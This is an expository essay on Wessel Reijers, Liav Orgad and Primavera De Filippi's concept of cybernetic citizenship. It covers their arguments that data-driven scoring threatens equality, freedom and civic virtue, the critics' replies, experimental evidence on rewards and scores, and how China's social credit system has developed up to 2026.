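# Cybernetic citizenship: Wessel Reijers on governing citizens by data and feedback

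## What cybernetic citizenship means and where the idea came from

Cybernetic citizenship is a form of citizenship in which technical systems track what people do, evaluate it against set goals and feed the result back as rewards or restrictions. The name combines cybernetics, the study of how machines, organisms and societies steer themselves through information and feedback, with citizenship, or membership of a political community. The philosopher of technology Wessel Reijers developed the concept with two legal scholars, Liav Orgad and Primavera De Filippi, largely by thinking about China's social credit system. That system is a set of national policies and local schemes that record the trustworthiness of people, firms and officials and attach consequences to it. It links official lists of people who broke trust (blacklists) and people who kept it (redlists) with various city experiments,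 but does not give each citizen a single overall score.

### The authors and their texts

TU Wien's short biography, *Wessel Reijers*, lists a doctorate in technology ethics from Dublin City University, a fellowship at the European University Institute in Florence and a post in media studies at Paderborn University. Reijers also worked on BlockchainGov, a research project led by De Filippi, a researcher at the CNRS, the French national research centre. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, Orgad, who works on citizenship law, directed Global Citizenship Governance, the research group in Florence that connects him with Reijers.

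The first text is Reijers's essay *How to Make the Perfect Citizen?* (2019), published that June on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law. Reijers argued that scoring citizens weakens civic virtue and favours dictatorial rule, but he did not use the word "cybernetic". The essay opened an online debate, and that November Orgad and Reijers collected the contributions in *A Dystopian Future?* (2019), including one by De Filippi and one by Orgad.

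The term "cybernetic citizenship" came with the next text, *How to Make the Perfect Citizen?* (2020), a long paper on Chinese social credit in which Orgad and Reijers reused the essay's title. The abstract presents cybernetic citizenship as a new form of citizenship governance. They dated the draft 1 April 2020 but last revised the online record in January 2022, so the abstract's wording may be later than the draft. The Vanderbilt Journal of Transnational Law published the finished article in its November 2021 issue. In the introduction, reprinted in the blog post *Liberal Democratic Engagement With Chinese Social Credit* (2022), Orgad and Reijers explain that they wanted a new term because thinkers laid the foundations of today's citizenship regimes long before automated systems existed, and scholars had mostly ignored what such systems do to citizenship.

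*The rise of cybernetic citizenship* (Reijers, Orgad and De Filippi, 2022) is the fullest statement of the concept. It first sets out the concept apart from the Chinese case, then applies it to that case. The article went online on 20 May 2022 and appeared in *Citizenship Studies*, volume 27, issue 2, in 2023.

### Three ideas from cybernetics

Cybernetics took shape as a discipline around the end of the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the psychiatrist Ross Ashby, the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson and others began to describe people and machines as parts of one communication network. Early computers, mostly military, gave them the model of a device that gathers information from its surroundings and uses feedback to turn it into behaviour. At first they concentrated on fairly closed systems with negative feedback, which corrects deviations, as a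 thermostat does. Reijers and colleagues argue that current systems differ because they are open to their environment, adapt to changes in it, and also contain positive feedback, which amplifies changes.

From this large field, the three authors take the idea of a *networked system* for their account of citizenship. A network is flat, so its nodes exchange information and no centre commands them. In a system, the parts also work together towards ends, and some parts stand above others. The internet is a network, but the Domain Name System, which matches website names to addresses, is a hierarchy nested inside it. Such a hierarchy can also form from below, as the order of results in a Google search does.

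In *recursive feedback*, a system takes in the results of past behaviour and adjusts what it does next. The system has to sense its environment, process the information and produce a change in behaviour. The authors like to contrast this with a clock, which repeats the same movement whatever happens around it. A system with recursive feedback can use an accident to anticipate the next one. They compare this with a child learning a language and count machine learning as an example of recursive feedback.

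*Informatisation* means turning people and events into data that can be calculated, combined and acted on. The authors draw on the philosopher Jos de Mul, for whom a phenomenon must become programmable, synthesisable and manipulable. Their example is genetic modification, in which an engineer treats genes as code, assembles that code for a purpose such as eradicating a disease, and so overcomes a natural limit. When the idea is applied to citizens, a cybernetic system can respond to a person only through the information it has about them, so it cannot respond to a good deed that left no record.

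### Two views of citizenship

Reijers and his co-authors define citizenship, in its most basic sense, as equal membership in a self-governing political community. They distinguish two ways of looking at it.

One view of citizenship is about rights. The sociologist T.H. Marshall described modern citizenship as a gradual growth of rights, first civil, then political, and then social rights such as education and healthcare. After the Second World War, citizenship also became a route to human rights beyond the state's borders, so that a French citizen living in Germany can appeal to European human rights law. The authors see a paradox in this, since rights that supposedly belong to everyone depend in practice on having legal status in a particular state. They quote the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who called citizenship a "right to have rights".

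The other view comes from sociology and anthropology, and looks at everyday membership. On this view, being German takes more than a German passport. It also takes a shared sense of history and culture and some German way of doing things. People often use this idea to separate "real" citizens from the rest, which is one reason to keep it apart from legal status. A person can lose everyday standing while keeping every formal right, and long-settled residents without a passport can have everyday standing without legal citizenship.

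The discussion below uses both views. Most of the systems the authors discuss affect what people can do with their formal citizenship without changing whether they hold it.

### The steersman

"Cybernetics" comes from *kybernetes*, the Greek word for a ship's pilot, and the authors use the etymology to argue that the cybernetic view of citizenship is very old. In the *Republic*, Plato compared the city to a ship whose owner knows nothing of navigation. He argued that experts should govern the citizens, just as the pilot, who knows how to navigate, should be in charge of the ship. Aristotle extended the image to the whole crew in the *Politics*. The rower, the lookout and the helmsman each have a virtue specific to their job, but they share the task of keeping the voyage safe. Citizens likewise share the task of keeping the community safe. Since Aristotle held that the community is its constitution,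 what makes someone a good citizen depends on the constitution they live under.

The authors understandably consider Aristotle's version more fully cybernetic, because it relates each person's conduct to a common end. The lineage is looser than they suggest, though. The pilot adapts to wind and weather, which is a kind of feedback, but in the passage they quote from Aristotle, nobody receives information about the citizens' behaviour and uses it to adjust that behaviour. Greek political thought supplies the ideas of steering and a shared end, but the feedback loop came later.

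Governing by feedback also stayed small in scale for a long time, because it takes organisation and technology that political communities did not have. The early examples are therefore units with stable boundaries. In Jeremy Bentham's Panopticon, a prison design, inmates regulate their own behaviour because a guard might be watching at any moment. Schools did something similar with grades, and factories with Frederick Taylor's scientific management. A whole society was too large and complicated to govern this way. Reijers and colleagues believe that this obstacle is now disappearing, because networked devices and data-processing systems have entered nearly every part of life.

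### Space, time and interaction

The authors describe the resulting shift as three changes, which one of their examples helps explain. A tax officer checks a citizen's return, finds a mistake and sends it back for correction. The officer learns something about how people go wrong, and the citizen learns how to file. This is already recursive feedback, even without a computer. If an algorithm does the checking instead, it looks for patterns in past filings and assigns each citizen a risk score, which is the probability that the person will file correctly. The authors use the example only for the change in time, but it can also illustrate the other two changes.

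In *space*, citizens become connected nodes. Phones, cameras, sensors and radio-frequency chips lay a digital grid over physical places, and people have to be on it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, visitors checked in digitally when they entered a building so that health authorities could trace them after an outbreak there. Connection then becomes more a public duty than a free choice. The networked system also has a vertical side, in which institutions set measurable targets for individual behaviour. These targets serve the institutions' aims, which in turn serve some higher end that justifies the system. Reijers and his co-authors concede that citizenship always had an overarching end, "at least in spirit". But institutions can now relate one person's particular act to that end, much as a company relates a worker's output to its goals, so more connection gives them more room for control.

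A tax officer with a paper file sees one return. If the tax office also received data from employers and banks, it would see the taxpayer as a point where several streams of information meet, and it could compare every late or missing entry with its revenue target.

In *time*, citizenship becomes a process that draws on past records and predictions. A factory clock keeps running during a strike, whereas a cybernetic system might predict the strike and give the workers more free time to improve their mood. Such systems find statistical patterns in a whole population's behaviour and apply them to individuals. The tax algorithm therefore assesses a citizen partly by what other people with similar histories did, and it can do so before the citizen has filed anything.

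The authors describe the exchange between officer and citizen as mutual adaptation, and they treat the algorithm as an automated version of it. But automation may also remove something they do not mention. The returned form told the citizen what was wrong, whereas a risk score can stay inside the office, so the office keeps learning while the citizen learns nothing. Whether the feedback reaches the citizen seems a rather important difference, but the term "recursive feedback" covers both cases.

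In *interaction*, citizens and institutions come to deal with each other through metrics. Politicians, universities and hospitals get ratings and rankings, while citizens get grades, consumer scores and, in parts of the Chinese system, citizen scores. The authors think these metrics need common standards before they can govern anything. Greenwich Mean Time, for example, replaced a patchwork of local times, and European universities now count study in a shared credit system. The metrics must also be interoperable, so that a measure of someone's social media activity could feed into a credit score. Finally, they need incentives, because people won't change their behaviour for a score that has no consequences. A city might reward public service or punish traffic offences in the hope that citizens begin to regulate themselves.

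The tax office now treats the taxpayer's honesty as a probability. This has few further consequences while the office uses the probability only to decide which returns to check, and such automated checks alone are not cybernetic citizenship in the full sense of the term. They would become so if other agencies used the same probability to grant benefits or impose restrictions, because the taxpayer's conduct in one area of life would then affect how public institutions treated that person in others.

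Reijers and his co-authors use these three changes to make a moral case that cybernetic citizenship threatens equality, freedom and civic virtue. They present the changes as a tendency, parts of which appear in existing projects. They discuss only relations between citizens and their own institutions, not how states rank one another's citizens.

### Neighbouring concepts

The three authors call their article the first philosophical discussion of cybernetic citizenship. Dorien Zandbergen and Justus Uitermark had already used the term, in a much more positive sense, in *In search of the Smart Citizen* (2020), an ethnographic study that first appeared online in 2019.

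Zandbergen and Uitermark studied a project in Amsterdam that lent residents 75 sensor kits for measuring the air around their homes. Some residents wanted evidence, like the couple on a houseboat who hoped to show that passing leisure boats polluted the canal and to get stricter rules. Zandbergen and Uitermark call this republican citizenship, in which people collect facts to argue with the authorities in public. By that standard the project failed, because an expert from the municipal health service told the participants that the sensors were not sensitive enough to measure normal levels of nitrogen dioxide. Yet 28 of the 35 participants who answered a survey said the project had partly met their expectations. Zandbergen and Uitermark suggest that many also enjoyed the kits in another way, which they call cybernetic. These participants liked living in an environment full of information and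 adjusting to it as they went. One wanted to know from hour to hour which windows to open. Another played at finding correlations between noise and the time of day.

In Amsterdam, citizens held the sensors and received the feedback, whereas in the account by Reijers and his co-authors, institutions hold the data and the feedback arrives as a reward or a restriction. *The rise of cybernetic citizenship* cites the Amsterdam study for the point that built environments can tie people to a hierarchy of ends, but does not discuss the study's finding that cybernetic practices need not be authoritarian. That finding is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks feedback itself is the danger, but less of one for anyone who thinks the danger lies in who sets the ends and what depends on meeting them. The paper's emphasis on incentives suggests that Reijers and his co-authors hold the second view.

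A closer rival is "ordinal citizenship", which the sociologist Marion Fourcade (2021), in *Ordinal citizenship*, defined as a form of social inclusion that thrives on measurement, differentiation and hierarchy. Over the twentieth century, she argues, people fought for access to credit, and later to digital services, as they had fought for social rights. They gained access, but they also had to be visible to the systems that provide it, and those systems sort people. A person's place on some scale increasingly determines the terms on which they take part in social life. In the United States, a bad credit check can keep someone from renting a flat or getting a job. In Australia, welfare recipients who miss required activities collect demerit points that put their payments at risk.

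Fourcade also doubts that the scales measure merit. She argues that private scoring systems exist to extract value, so people may move up or down because a company changed its rules, regardless of what they did. Those who lose out are still likely to believe they deserved their place.

Christian Joppke, another sociologist of citizenship, sees the obsession with scoring as part of a larger change. In *From Liberal to Neoliberal Citizenship* (2021), he argues that benefits, and even admission to citizenship, have come to depend on individual merit and performance. Marshall had seen a movement from contract to status, in which people had rights because they were members, and Joppke sees a return to contract.

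Reijers and colleagues say they add to Fourcade's work by connecting the debate to the philosophy of technology, setting it within cybernetics, and tracing the conception of citizenship behind today's rankings back to the beginnings of political philosophy. They also argue that cybernetic citizenship does not belong to any single ideology. They grant that it has recently been aligned with neoliberalism, but note that both liberal and communist states embraced cybernetics in the past.

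The last of these claims separates them from Joppke more than from Fourcade. More than a year before their article appeared, *The unbearable rightness of being ranked* (Fourcade, 2021), a reply to Joppke, had already described ranking as a form that "may harbor many different ideological contents", with neoliberalism only one of them. Fourcade had also written about cybernetic feedback loops and Chinese social credit. The cybernetic frame does add a shift of attention from position to steering. Fourcade's ordinal citizenship is about where people stand relative to one another. But a tax officer who sends back a faulty return changes what the citizen does next without ranking anyone, and a blacklist can restrict people without putting them in any order. Cybernetic citizenship was designed to cover such cases, which Fourcade's concept fits poorly.

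The historical argument about ideology is weaker. Communist and liberal governments both took up cybernetic ideas, so the ideas are not tied to one ideology. But this does not show whether the same techniques affect citizens in the same way under both, because courts, elections and a free press may or may not limit the consequences of a score in either place.

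## Does scoring citizens damage equality, freedom and civic virtue?

Reijers, Orgad and De Filippi argue in *The rise of cybernetic citizenship* that governing citizens by data and feedback threatens equality, freedom and civic virtue. In their view, it makes rights depend on serving the government's aims, turns a secure status into one that people must keep earning, and replaces excellence with measurable effectiveness as the standard of civic virtue. Much of the argument grew out of the 2019 debate that Orgad and Reijers collected, in which several contributors defended scoring or blamed its dangers on the institutions around it.

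### Rights that depend on conduct

The argument about equality starts from the idea that people hold rights simply because they are citizens. Arendt compared the public sphere to the space inside a city wall, which sets the same limits for everyone but doesn't direct what they do there. A scoring system instead ties what people can do to how well their conduct serves the government's aims. The authors call this an *architecture of ends*. People who behave differently and leave different digital traces get different access, so citizens with the same formal status are no longer equal.

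Governments already influence behaviour by means other than law, for example by nudging people or by making some choices more expensive. The authors think an architecture of ends goes further, because serving the government's aims can become the only way to get certain rights and privileges. They compare it to personalised pricing, in which an online shop sets a price for each customer based on their computer, location and searches. Some people consider this fairer than a single price, since it takes account of each person's means. But a state that works this way stops treating people as citizens, or as members of a group such as students or the elderly, and judges each of them by what they have done.

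The authors mention rights and privileges together without explaining how losing a privilege amounts to losing a right. Often it doesn't. If a city gives free museum tickets to volunteers, everyone else keeps all their rights. But losing a privilege does seem to amount to losing a right in two situations. Sometimes people need the privilege in order to use the right. Someone banned from trains still has freedom of assembly, but may have no way to reach a demonstration in the capital. In other cases the good is scarce, so rewarding some people leaves less for others. If high scorers move up the waiting list for social housing, low scorers wait longer for something they have an equal claim to.

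Conduct affects rights in every legal system. Courts take away driving licences and send people to prison, and few people think this violates equal citizenship. They accept it because a law defined the offence beforehand and applies to everyone, and because the accused can answer the charge. The claim that rights never depend on conduct is therefore too strong, and the equality argument also needs to cover how authorities make these decisions.

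### A status that people must keep earning

The authors' argument about freedom provides some of that support. Citizenship normally lasts for life, and people do not have to earn it. This gives them what Arendt called duration, a stable position from which they can criticise the government or start a political project. If rights depend on a record that officials keep updating, people can later lose the rights they have now. They also may not know the rules. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that laws should, among other things, be public, clear and not retroactive, and the authors point out that a score need not rest on law.

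De Filippi had already set out this legal side in the 2019 debate. She started from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that four forces regulate people: law, social norms, markets and technical architecture, or code. In her view, social credit moves regulation away from law. Code collects the data and produces the score, incentives make the score matter, and social pressure adds to their effect. Governments can then steer conduct that would be hard to regulate by statute, such as how often people visit elderly relatives. The computer systems of banks, schools and transport companies apply the penalties automatically, and people who think an entry is wrong have little chance of appeal.

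She also objects that someone with a low score can be refused a visa, a mortgage, a train ticket and a school place all at once, which she thinks violates the principle against punishing anyone twice for the same offence. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, disputed in the same debate that Chinese social credit generally works this way. The principle may not quite fit, since a court can both fine a drunk driver and withdraw the licence. But one judge can then consider the combined penalty, whereas nobody decides whether the total is proportionate when separate bodies each react to the same score. This seems the more serious objection, and it holds even if each restriction is mild.

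In his 2019 essay, Reijers made a different argument about freedom, using Arendt's concept of labour, the endless round of producing and consuming that keeps people alive. If cleaning the neighbourhood or joining an online discussion affects whether someone can buy a train ticket, civic activity becomes part of making a living. Each activity may remain voluntary, but nobody can safely ignore the score. Unlike a factory worker, who is free of the manager after a shift, a citizen is subject to the score at all times. The 2022 article adds that people who spend their time keeping up their standing have less time for politics.

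Reijers also compares the score with a criminal record. A major crime becomes part of a person's history as a good or bad citizen, and there are reasons to leave out minor offences. A social credit system, as he defines it, extends the permanent record to many kinds of everyday behaviour.

### What scores do to civic virtue

The argument about virtue rests on a distinction between effectiveness and excellence. Effective citizens do what institutions need, such as paying taxes, and outside rewards or penalties are enough to motivate them. Excellence belongs to democratic life, in which people speak and act together. It requires them to care about what the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre called *internal goods*, which people can gain only by doing an activity well. A chess player who cheats can win prize money, but not the satisfaction of a well-played game. A scoring system can record that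 someone paid a bill on time, but not whether they are honest. Wanting a good score therefore gives people a reason to produce the right record, but no further reason to become honest.

The three authors expect institutions to value obedient citizens more than vigilant ones who challenge them. They think citizens will have less reason to try anything politically new, and they also expect people to game the scoring. De Filippi imagined someone lying to get into community service that earns points.

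In his 2019 essay Reijers had gone further, arguing that a score cannot promote virtue at all. Following Aristotle, he held that courageous people achieve their aim in the courageous act itself, whereas a score is always an aim outside the act. Following Arendt, he added that virtuous citizens distinguish themselves in public, often in unexpected ways. To score conduct, officials have to list good and bad deeds beforehand, and no list can include the exceptional act. A donation to charity may be listed, but it hardly distinguishes the donor, and Reijers concluded that scores reward conformity.

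The philosopher Alberto Romele replied that nobody acts without some interest. People who grew up with the Aristotelian ideal also follow rules that others taught them, and they recognise and judge one another by those rules. He is probably right about motives. But people who share a practice can argue about what counts as doing it well, which citizens can't do in the same way when a catalogue sets the standard.

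Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, who work on law and computing, replied more narrowly that scores on an open scale, such as school results, can encourage people to excel, although only by established criteria. But they shared part of Reijers's worry. Pervasive scoring could crowd out moral choice, they argued, because people who behave well merely to avoid a sanction may never have to weigh self-interest against duty.

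De Filippi's most original point is that credit for good deeds can let people do harm without penalty. In an invented city, residents start with 1,000 points and keep their benefits as long as they have at least that many. A shift at the food bank earns them 10 points, and dumping rubble in the park loses them 50. A resident who has worked eight shifts has 1,080 points. If she then dumps her rubble, she still has 1,030 and keeps her benefits, while a neighbour with exactly 1,000 points would lose his for the same act. The city could prevent this by not letting good deeds cancel offences, but it would then need two separate records, more like a redlist and a blacklist than an overall score.

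### The case for a fair score

Jens van 't Klooster, a political theorist who wrote the opening reply to Reijers, thinks that critics hold scores to a standard they never apply to markets. Markets shape citizens too, by rewarding people who are good at anticipating prices. But markets reward virtue poorly, because people who work diligently all their lives rarely earn the most, and earnings often depend more on what someone's parents did than on what they did themselves. Thinkers as different as John Rawls, Elizabeth Anderson and Friedrich Hayek therefore stopped asking whether markets reward virtue and asked instead whether the results are justifiable. Van 't Klooster argues that social credit meets that standard.

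He also thinks a score could be fairer than a market, because citizens could decide by democratic debate which conduct deserves a reward and make the reward proportionate to it. Unpaid care is perhaps the best example. Someone who spends ten years looking after a disabled parent earns nothing for it on the market, but a score could count those years. In the same debate, the philosopher Mirjam Müller doubted that this would change much if women went on doing most of the care, or if the groups already in power decided which conduct counts.

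Van 't Klooster's weakest claim is that scores are forward-looking because they predict conduct, since the predictions come from past records. His comparison of scores with markets is stronger. Anyone who objects that scores make people act for outside rewards has to explain why wages are acceptable. One answer is that a low wage is not an official judgment that the worker is a bad citizen. Another is that a city with a score still has a market, and people who do badly in one may well do badly in the other.

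### Is the score at fault, or the institutions?

Van 't Klooster concedes that opaque rules, surveillance and the lack of appeals are real problems, but he attributes them to political institutions rather than to scoring itself. The legal scholars Mathias Siems and Daithí Mac Síthigh similarly think that regulation will determine whether any rating system, Chinese or Western, becomes oppressive. Western countries already have credit scores, no-fly lists and ratings for drivers and hosts. Siems and Mac Síthigh do not expect a single law on ratings, because data protection, anti-discrimination and competition law would each cover a part.

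Jiahong Chen, then a research fellow at the University of Nottingham, answers that officials have a motive to widen these schemes. China's central policy documents of 2014 and 2016 provided for blacklists and redlists but did not mention scores. Cities then introduced points for activities such as volunteering and giving blood. Chen expects officials in a democracy to face the same temptation. A council might award points for buying local products, or use scores to allocate social housing because that is easier than assessing each applicant's needs. Each extension could serve a legitimate aim and still avoid public debate. Chen thinks the likely result is a "digital bureaucracy" rather than a republic or a dictatorship. However, the evidence of widening comes from China and the democratic examples are hypothetical, so Chen has shown a risk that regulators would have to manage, not that they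 must fail.

Suppose a parliament adopts a citizen score after open debate, publishes the rules, limits the data and gives everyone a right of appeal. That would answer most of De Filippi's legal complaints, but a majority would still have officially defined the good citizen, and people who reject the definition would lose points for living by their own. Costica Dumbrava, a citizenship scholar who also took part in the debate, noted that people disagree about what good citizenship is. A scheme must either keep to a bland minimum or favour some views over others. This matters most for the government's opponents, who need to be able to keep their standing after losing a vote.

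Reijers's own reservations fit this result. He accepted that a score is less problematic if it covers few activities, or if it rates people only in a limited role, for example as drivers, and not as citizens. He also warned that his Western philosophical perspective is probably incompatible in some respects with Confucian political thought. His objection is therefore mainly to general scores that rate the whole person. Good institutions answer more of that objection than he suggests, but not all of it.

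### Do rewards displace civic motives?

The other main disagreement depends partly on evidence about whether rewards weaken people's civic motives. If they don't, a score may be crude but does less harm than Reijers fears. The classic evidence against rewards comes from *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which combined 128 studies. Rewards for taking part in a task, finishing it or doing it well made people less inclined to continue when they had a free choice, by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Positive feedback made people more inclined to continue, by 0.33 standard deviations.

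In *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, Promberger and Marteau (2013) found strong evidence of this effect in psychology for simple tasks that people were already motivated to do. In economics, they found evidence of it in settings where the parties' interests conflict. Both conditions can occur in civic life, since committed volunteers are already motivated, and taxpayers and tax offices often want different things.

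Field studies are more favourable to rewards. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review based heavily on blood donation research, concludes that the negative findings come mostly from surveys and laboratory studies. Among actual donors, rewards such as T-shirts and gift cards increased donations, and donors gave no less after the rewards ended than before they began. In northern Ohio, however, some of the increase at blood drives with rewards came from donors who would otherwise have gone to neighbouring drives without them. The review also discusses moral self-licensing, in which people feel entitled to behave worse after doing something good. De Filippi's argument about surplus credit depends on a mechanism like this, but the review mentions it only as something that rewards may make worse.

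The best test of rewarding a single civic act is a Swedish vaccination trial. Researchers randomly offered 1,131 people 200 kronor, about 24 dollars, for a first COVID-19 dose, and made no offer to 3,888 others. The offer raised uptake by 4 percentage points. Schneider, Campos-Mercade and colleagues (2023), in *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences*, then followed both groups through vaccination records and surveys. They found no sign that the offer made people less likely to take later doses without payment or to give blood. On an index of people's sense of duty to get vaccinated for the good of society, the groups differed by 0.001 standard deviations. For every outcome, the data ruled out harm of 0.2 standard deviations or more. A one-time payment is very different from a permanent score, but the result is evidence against the idea that any reward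 corrupts civic virtue.

Later evidence is less reassuring. In a donation game, Lancker et al. (2025) found that private incentives crowded out intrinsic motivation even beyond the range they covered, most strongly among generous donors. Framing may also matter. *The effects of social norms on motivation crowding* (2019) describes an experiment in Qinghai, China, in which a carefully framed payment strengthened a conservation norm, even after the payment ended.

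Other research is relevant to what a score leaves out. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis covering 40 years, found that incentives better predicted how much people did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. This resembles the distinction between effectiveness and excellence, although performance is not the same as civic virtue. *Private and public spheres and prosociality* presents a theoretical model in which making one good activity more visible encourages it but can crowd out others, because people have less need to prove themselves through them. If the model is right, a city that scores volunteering might increase it but reduce unrecorded help.

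Researchers have also tested scores directly, though only in mock scoring systems. Loefflad, Chen and Grossklags (2024), in *Social Scoring Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, analysed how 148 people, mostly students, played a repeated trust game in groups of four. In each round one player could send money to another, the experimenters multiplied it, and the receiver decided how much to return. In two versions, receivers who returned too little could have their grade lowered on a scale from A to E, and senders could check that grade. Receivers returned 52 per cent on average when they got only reminders to be fair, 59 per cent when they knew their grade but not the points behind it, and 67 per cent when they knew both.

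The score improved conduct, and it worked better when people saw more of the feedback about themselves. It also made senders harsh toward partners with low grades. In the version with visible points, they sent partners with a C about 6.7 units less, out of a possible 10, than partners with an A. In the opaque version, the gap was 3.5 units. The experimenters never removed the score, so nobody knows whether the fairer conduct would have lasted without it.

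Genevsky (2025), in *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust*, got a less favourable result from three experiments with 1,116, 773 and 557 people. Participants answered questions about their finances, social status and moral behaviour and received a grade of A, B or C. They believed the grade reflected their answers, but it was random and never changed. People contributed less to a common fund when they could see one another's grades. In a trust game, they also sent about 0.17 fewer credits out of 10 in the round with grades. Everyone played the round without grades first, which may explain some of the drop.

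The different designs probably account for much of the contrast. In Munich, players could protect their grade by playing fairly, whereas Genevsky's participants could not change theirs. Neither design shows whether a score displaces civic motives, but low scorers fared badly in both. Genevsky's participants returned less to low-graded senders than to high-graded senders who had sent the same amount, and they gave low-graded players less credit for generosity, even though the grades were random. This supports the objection about equality more than the one about virtue, and the unequal treatment came from other players without any official penalty.

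## Do existing systems in China and in democracies fit the description?

Reijers and his co-authors believe that cybernetic citizenship already exists in part, and most of their evidence comes from China. *The rise of cybernetic citizenship* traces social credit to the late 1990s, when officials wanted something like American credit reporting because commercial scandals had made people distrust companies. The Communist Party later widened the aim from paying debts to being trustworthy in general.

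### The Chinese evidence

The linked lists are the strongest part of this evidence. Government agencies keep their own blacklists and redlists, share them through a national platform and agree to apply one another's penalties. Someone on one blacklist can therefore face restrictions from agencies that had nothing to do with the original offence. Cities also compete to become "model cities" and run their own experiments. In some, residents lose points for leaving rubbish in a hallway and gain points for helping elderly people.

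Reijers and his co-authors use City Brain in Hangzhou as their example of prediction. It began by managing traffic and now also helps with parking, subsidies and policing, using data from public departments, partner companies and residents. They report that it "allegedly" solved the city's traffic problem and made the police more efficient, but the sources they cite for its success are Chinese state and party outlets. A bigger problem is that they never show City Brain attaching rewards or restrictions to a person's record, since a system can use feedback to predict congestion without changing a driver's standing as a citizen.

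Suzhou is a better example. Its Fragrans Score mainly rewards trustworthy residents, using a formula the city never published. In September 2020 the city added a "Civilization Code", which gave each user 1,000 points. According to China Daily, users lost 50 points for running a red light and 100 for drunk driving, and earned extra points for volunteering. After an online outcry, the city said within days that it would keep the code separate from social credit. An official told Sixth Tone that the code was still in its trial phase, and the city said participation would not be mandatory. It then withdrew the code, as Global Voices reported in *A Chinese city withdraws 'civility code' following online criticism* (2020). The case shows that officials wanted a general score for conduct and that public criticism could stop one.

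### Does China have the system that Reijers described?

Jeremy Daum argued in the 2019 debate that China's social credit system does not fit the description. He divides social credit into three parts with different goals and methods: financial credit reporting, the enforcement of laws through blacklists, and moral education about honesty. Like Chen, he points out that the central policy documents mention no citizen score. A few dozen places had created scores as part of moral education, but they deducted points for breaking the law, and the consequences were trivial next to the legal penalty for an offense such as drunk driving. Even the best-known schemes affected daily life so little that most citizens had never heard of them.

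Daum grants that blacklists can have consequences in unrelated fields. For example, a company that sells tainted food may have trouble getting permission to trade securities. But the notorious bans on plane tickets and other expensive purchases come almost entirely from one list, the courts' list of people who refuse to obey a judgment. He also thinks social credit adds little surveillance, because it mostly combines records the government already has, such as fines and licences.

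He also thinks that getting this wrong does harm because it distracts people from the surveillance in Xinjiang and from unjust laws, such as limits on speech, that social credit may help to enforce. And if people see China as a caricature of total control, milder forms of control in democracies can seem acceptable by comparison.

Later fieldwork supports much of this, but not all. SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a Stanford research brief, summarises a 2024 study by Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas. They analysed the 2019 rules of a city of one million people, which they call Meritown, and conducted more than 100 interviews. Every adult started with 1,000 points, and 389 rules could change the total. Top scorers got discounts on heating bills, while people in the lowest grade faced police monitoring.

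Existing law covered 66 per cent of the offences, as Daum would expect. The other third gave officials power over conduct that the law did not cover. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. De Filippi's worry that good deeds could cancel bad ones was also realistic, since 300 hours of volunteering made up for abusing a family member. The rules were also unequal. Rural residents faced 28 per cent of the penalties but had only 6 per cent of the opportunities for rewards, while urban residents faced 12 per cent of the penalties and had 48 per cent of the opportunities.

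Meritown fits the description of cybernetic citizenship very well. But it tracked a wider range of behaviour than any other city scheme in China, and only 19 of about 330 cities had such a scheme.

Daum's objection is most damaging to Reijers's 2019 definition, which requires a social credit system to trace behaviour, assign scores and base rewards or sanctions on those scores. The courts' blacklist has no score, so it doesn't qualify. By 2022 Reijers and his co-authors had accepted that the Chinese system was fragmented and had no master score. They also defined their new concept by feedback, so linked blacklists fit it.

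This seems a sensible correction, but much of the argument about excellence does not apply to a list of people who ignore court orders. Such a list is much less novel than a rating of the whole person, and it isn't meant to measure civic virtue. The objection about piling up penalties still applies. The 2022 article also returns at times to the idea of a rating, for instance when it describes the system as "generating a score" that decides which rights people get.

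### China in 2025 and 2026

Personal scoring has shrunk since Reijers and his co-authors gathered most of their evidence. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, an essay from 2024 or later, describes how this happened. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, told local governments to use points only for rewards. Some cities still blacklisted people during the pandemic for refusing masks or tests. Chinese lawyers had already criticised the blacklists for restricting citizens' rights without good reason, and at the end of 2020 the central government limited blacklisting to serious violations of the law. Cities then cancelled or quietly abandoned most of their experiments. Rongcheng, the best-known pilot, made its score voluntary and reduced the range of behaviour it covered. German journalists who visited in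 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

Two forecasts therefore failed. In 2019, Orgad expected the system to become mandatory in 2020. In the introduction to their 2021 paper, reprinted in *Liberal Democratic Engagement With Chinese Social Credit*, Orgad and Reijers wrote that China aimed to rate all citizens from a national database by the end of that year.

Blacklists have lasted much better. About nine million people are on the courts' list of those who defy judgments, and the penalties can be far out of proportion to the offense. Courts blacklisted some companies over fines of 500 yuan, about 70 dollars, and barred their executives from flying or leaving the country.

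The Communist Party and the central government set out their current policy in *Opinions on Improving the Social Credit System* (31 March 2025). Local governments may still evaluate individuals to help decide on rewards, but the evaluations may not include private information or information unrelated to credit. Any measure that reduces people's rights or adds to their duties needs a basis in national law, administrative regulations or local regulations. This addresses part of De Filippi's complaint about penalties without law, although the requirement is fairly weak because a local regulation is enough.

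Other parts of the policy expand the system. The authorities want new blacklists for the property market, the internet and recruitment, and credit records for people in professions such as medicine, teaching and domestic work. They also want closer credit supervision of live-streamers and independent online publishers, which could affect political speech. The policy also requires agencies to share credit information by default.

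China still doesn't have a national social credit law, which might settle what "credit" means. The government published a draft in November 2022, and Daum told a reporter that the draft brought no major change (*China just announced a new social credit law. Here's what it means*, reposted by Pearls and Irritations). The 2025 policy called again for a law. NPC Observer's bill-tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed the law as not enacted in January 2026.

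Negative records have become easier to remove, at least on paper. *Corporate Reputation in China*, a guide for companies by the law firm CMS, explains rules that took effect on 1 April 2026. Minor records stay public for at most three months, general ones for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. A company that has corrected the problem can apply for removal after the minimum period, and the record is removed automatically after the maximum. For individuals, the People's Bank of China made a one-time offer to remove records of overdue debts of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025, if borrowers repaid the debts by the end of March 2026. These were ordinary financial credit records, which have little to do with civic conduct.

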